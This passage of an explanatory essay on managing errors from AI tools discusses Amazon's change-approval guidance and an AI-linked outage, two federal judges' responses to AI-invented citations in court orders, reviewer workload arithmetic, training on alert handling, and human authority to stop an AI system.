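In the same guidance on code, Amazon still asks for human approval of most proposed changes. AWS sells software that implements many of these controls, and its guidance gives no catch rates or comparisons of harm before and after the controls were introduced. The guidance is good evidence of what a large company considers workable, but much weaker evidence that the approach reduces errors.

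The organisation with 200 errors a month could likewise reserve its reviewers for the riskiest cases. If they read only the riskiest 1,000 of the 9,370 unflagged outputs, they could spend 20 minutes on each and still use about a third of the hours needed to read everything. If those 1,000 outputs contained 20 of the remaining 60 errors and the reviewers caught 80% of those 20, they would find 16 errors, compared with 12 when they read everything. If the risk rules were poor and the 1,000 outputs contained only five errors, they would find four.

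An incident at Amazon's online shop shows why limits matter even when a person makes the decision. In March 2026, after press reports linked AI to several outages, Amazon said that only one incident had involved an AI tool. It said an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. The company updated its internal guidance and denied introducing new approval requirements.

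Fortune (2026) relays a more complicated account from the Financial Times, which reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents before someone deleted the reference. On either account, another approval would have helped only if the approver knew that the wiki was out of date, while limiting how much of the shop one change could affect would have helped regardless.

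### Two judges and two remedies

Two US federal judges chose different remedies after their chambers issued orders containing AI errors in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, kept AI but added checks. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to prepare a draft, which the chambers published by mistake before its usual review, so the reviewers never saw it. A second clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches the judge, and the clerks must attach a printed copy of every cited case.

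The printing rule helps expose invented cases, because nobody can print a case that does not exist and a missing attachment is easy to notice. It also puts the source in front of the reviewer. But it does not expose an invented quotation from a defendant, which the reviewer has to check against the case record. A second review does not help either if someone can still publish a draft that has skipped it. A filing system that rejected any order without both sign-offs would address the original failure better.

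Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and introduced several levels of review. Other judges and law professors think courts would gain more from embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The article also reports that Neals blamed the errors on a law student whose school, he said, already prohibited AI in internships. If so, the school's ban had already failed when Neals issued his own. Without software to enforce it, a ban is an administrative control rather than elimination, because it depends on every intern obeying it.

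### What training is still for

CDC's guide ranks training low but still tells employers to train people to use the other controls. For the organisation with 200 errors a month, the most valuable training may be in judging whether the machine check's flags are correct. If staff wrongly dismiss 10% of the 140 correct flags, 14 more errors get through, raising the total from 48 to 62. Staff can practise on a mixture of correct and false flags and find out afterwards which were which.

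Such practice can't make up for an alarm system that overwhelms people. In the 2009 Air France crash, the crew faced so many alerts that they had great difficulty recognising that the plane was in a stall, even though one of them was a stall warning. Designers have to keep the number of alerts manageable before anyone can train people to respond to them.

People also need training to handle the cases that the AI passes to them. In the example, the restriction helped because staff working alone made errors on only 1% of the unusual cases. If their skill declined and that rate doubled, the organisation would do better to give those cases back to the AI. Handling two thousand cases a month should keep a team in practice. If the AI passes on only a handful, the organisation has to schedule regular work without the AI, including rare kinds of case, so that staff have practised them before a real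 one arrives.

Finally, someone has to know when to stop the system. Ghanem counts this last-resort authority among three functions that remain with people, along with deciding what the system ought to do and answering for its results. Stopping the system can increase errors. If staff working without the AI erred on 1% of all 10,000 cases, there would be 100 errors a month instead of 48. If the checks kept catching the same share of the AI's errors, those errors would have to rise from 200 to about 417 a month before stopping it reduced the total. But a faulty update may produce errors that the checks don't recognise. If they caught none of the new errors, 52 extra ones would bring the monthly total to 100, the same as without the AI.

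The people with this authority therefore need to practise reading the monitoring data as well as pressing the button. They also need a plan for handling cases by hand afterwards. At 15 minutes a case, doing them all would take 2,500 hours a month, about two and a half times as long as reviewing the AI's output, so someone has to decide in advance which cases can wait.
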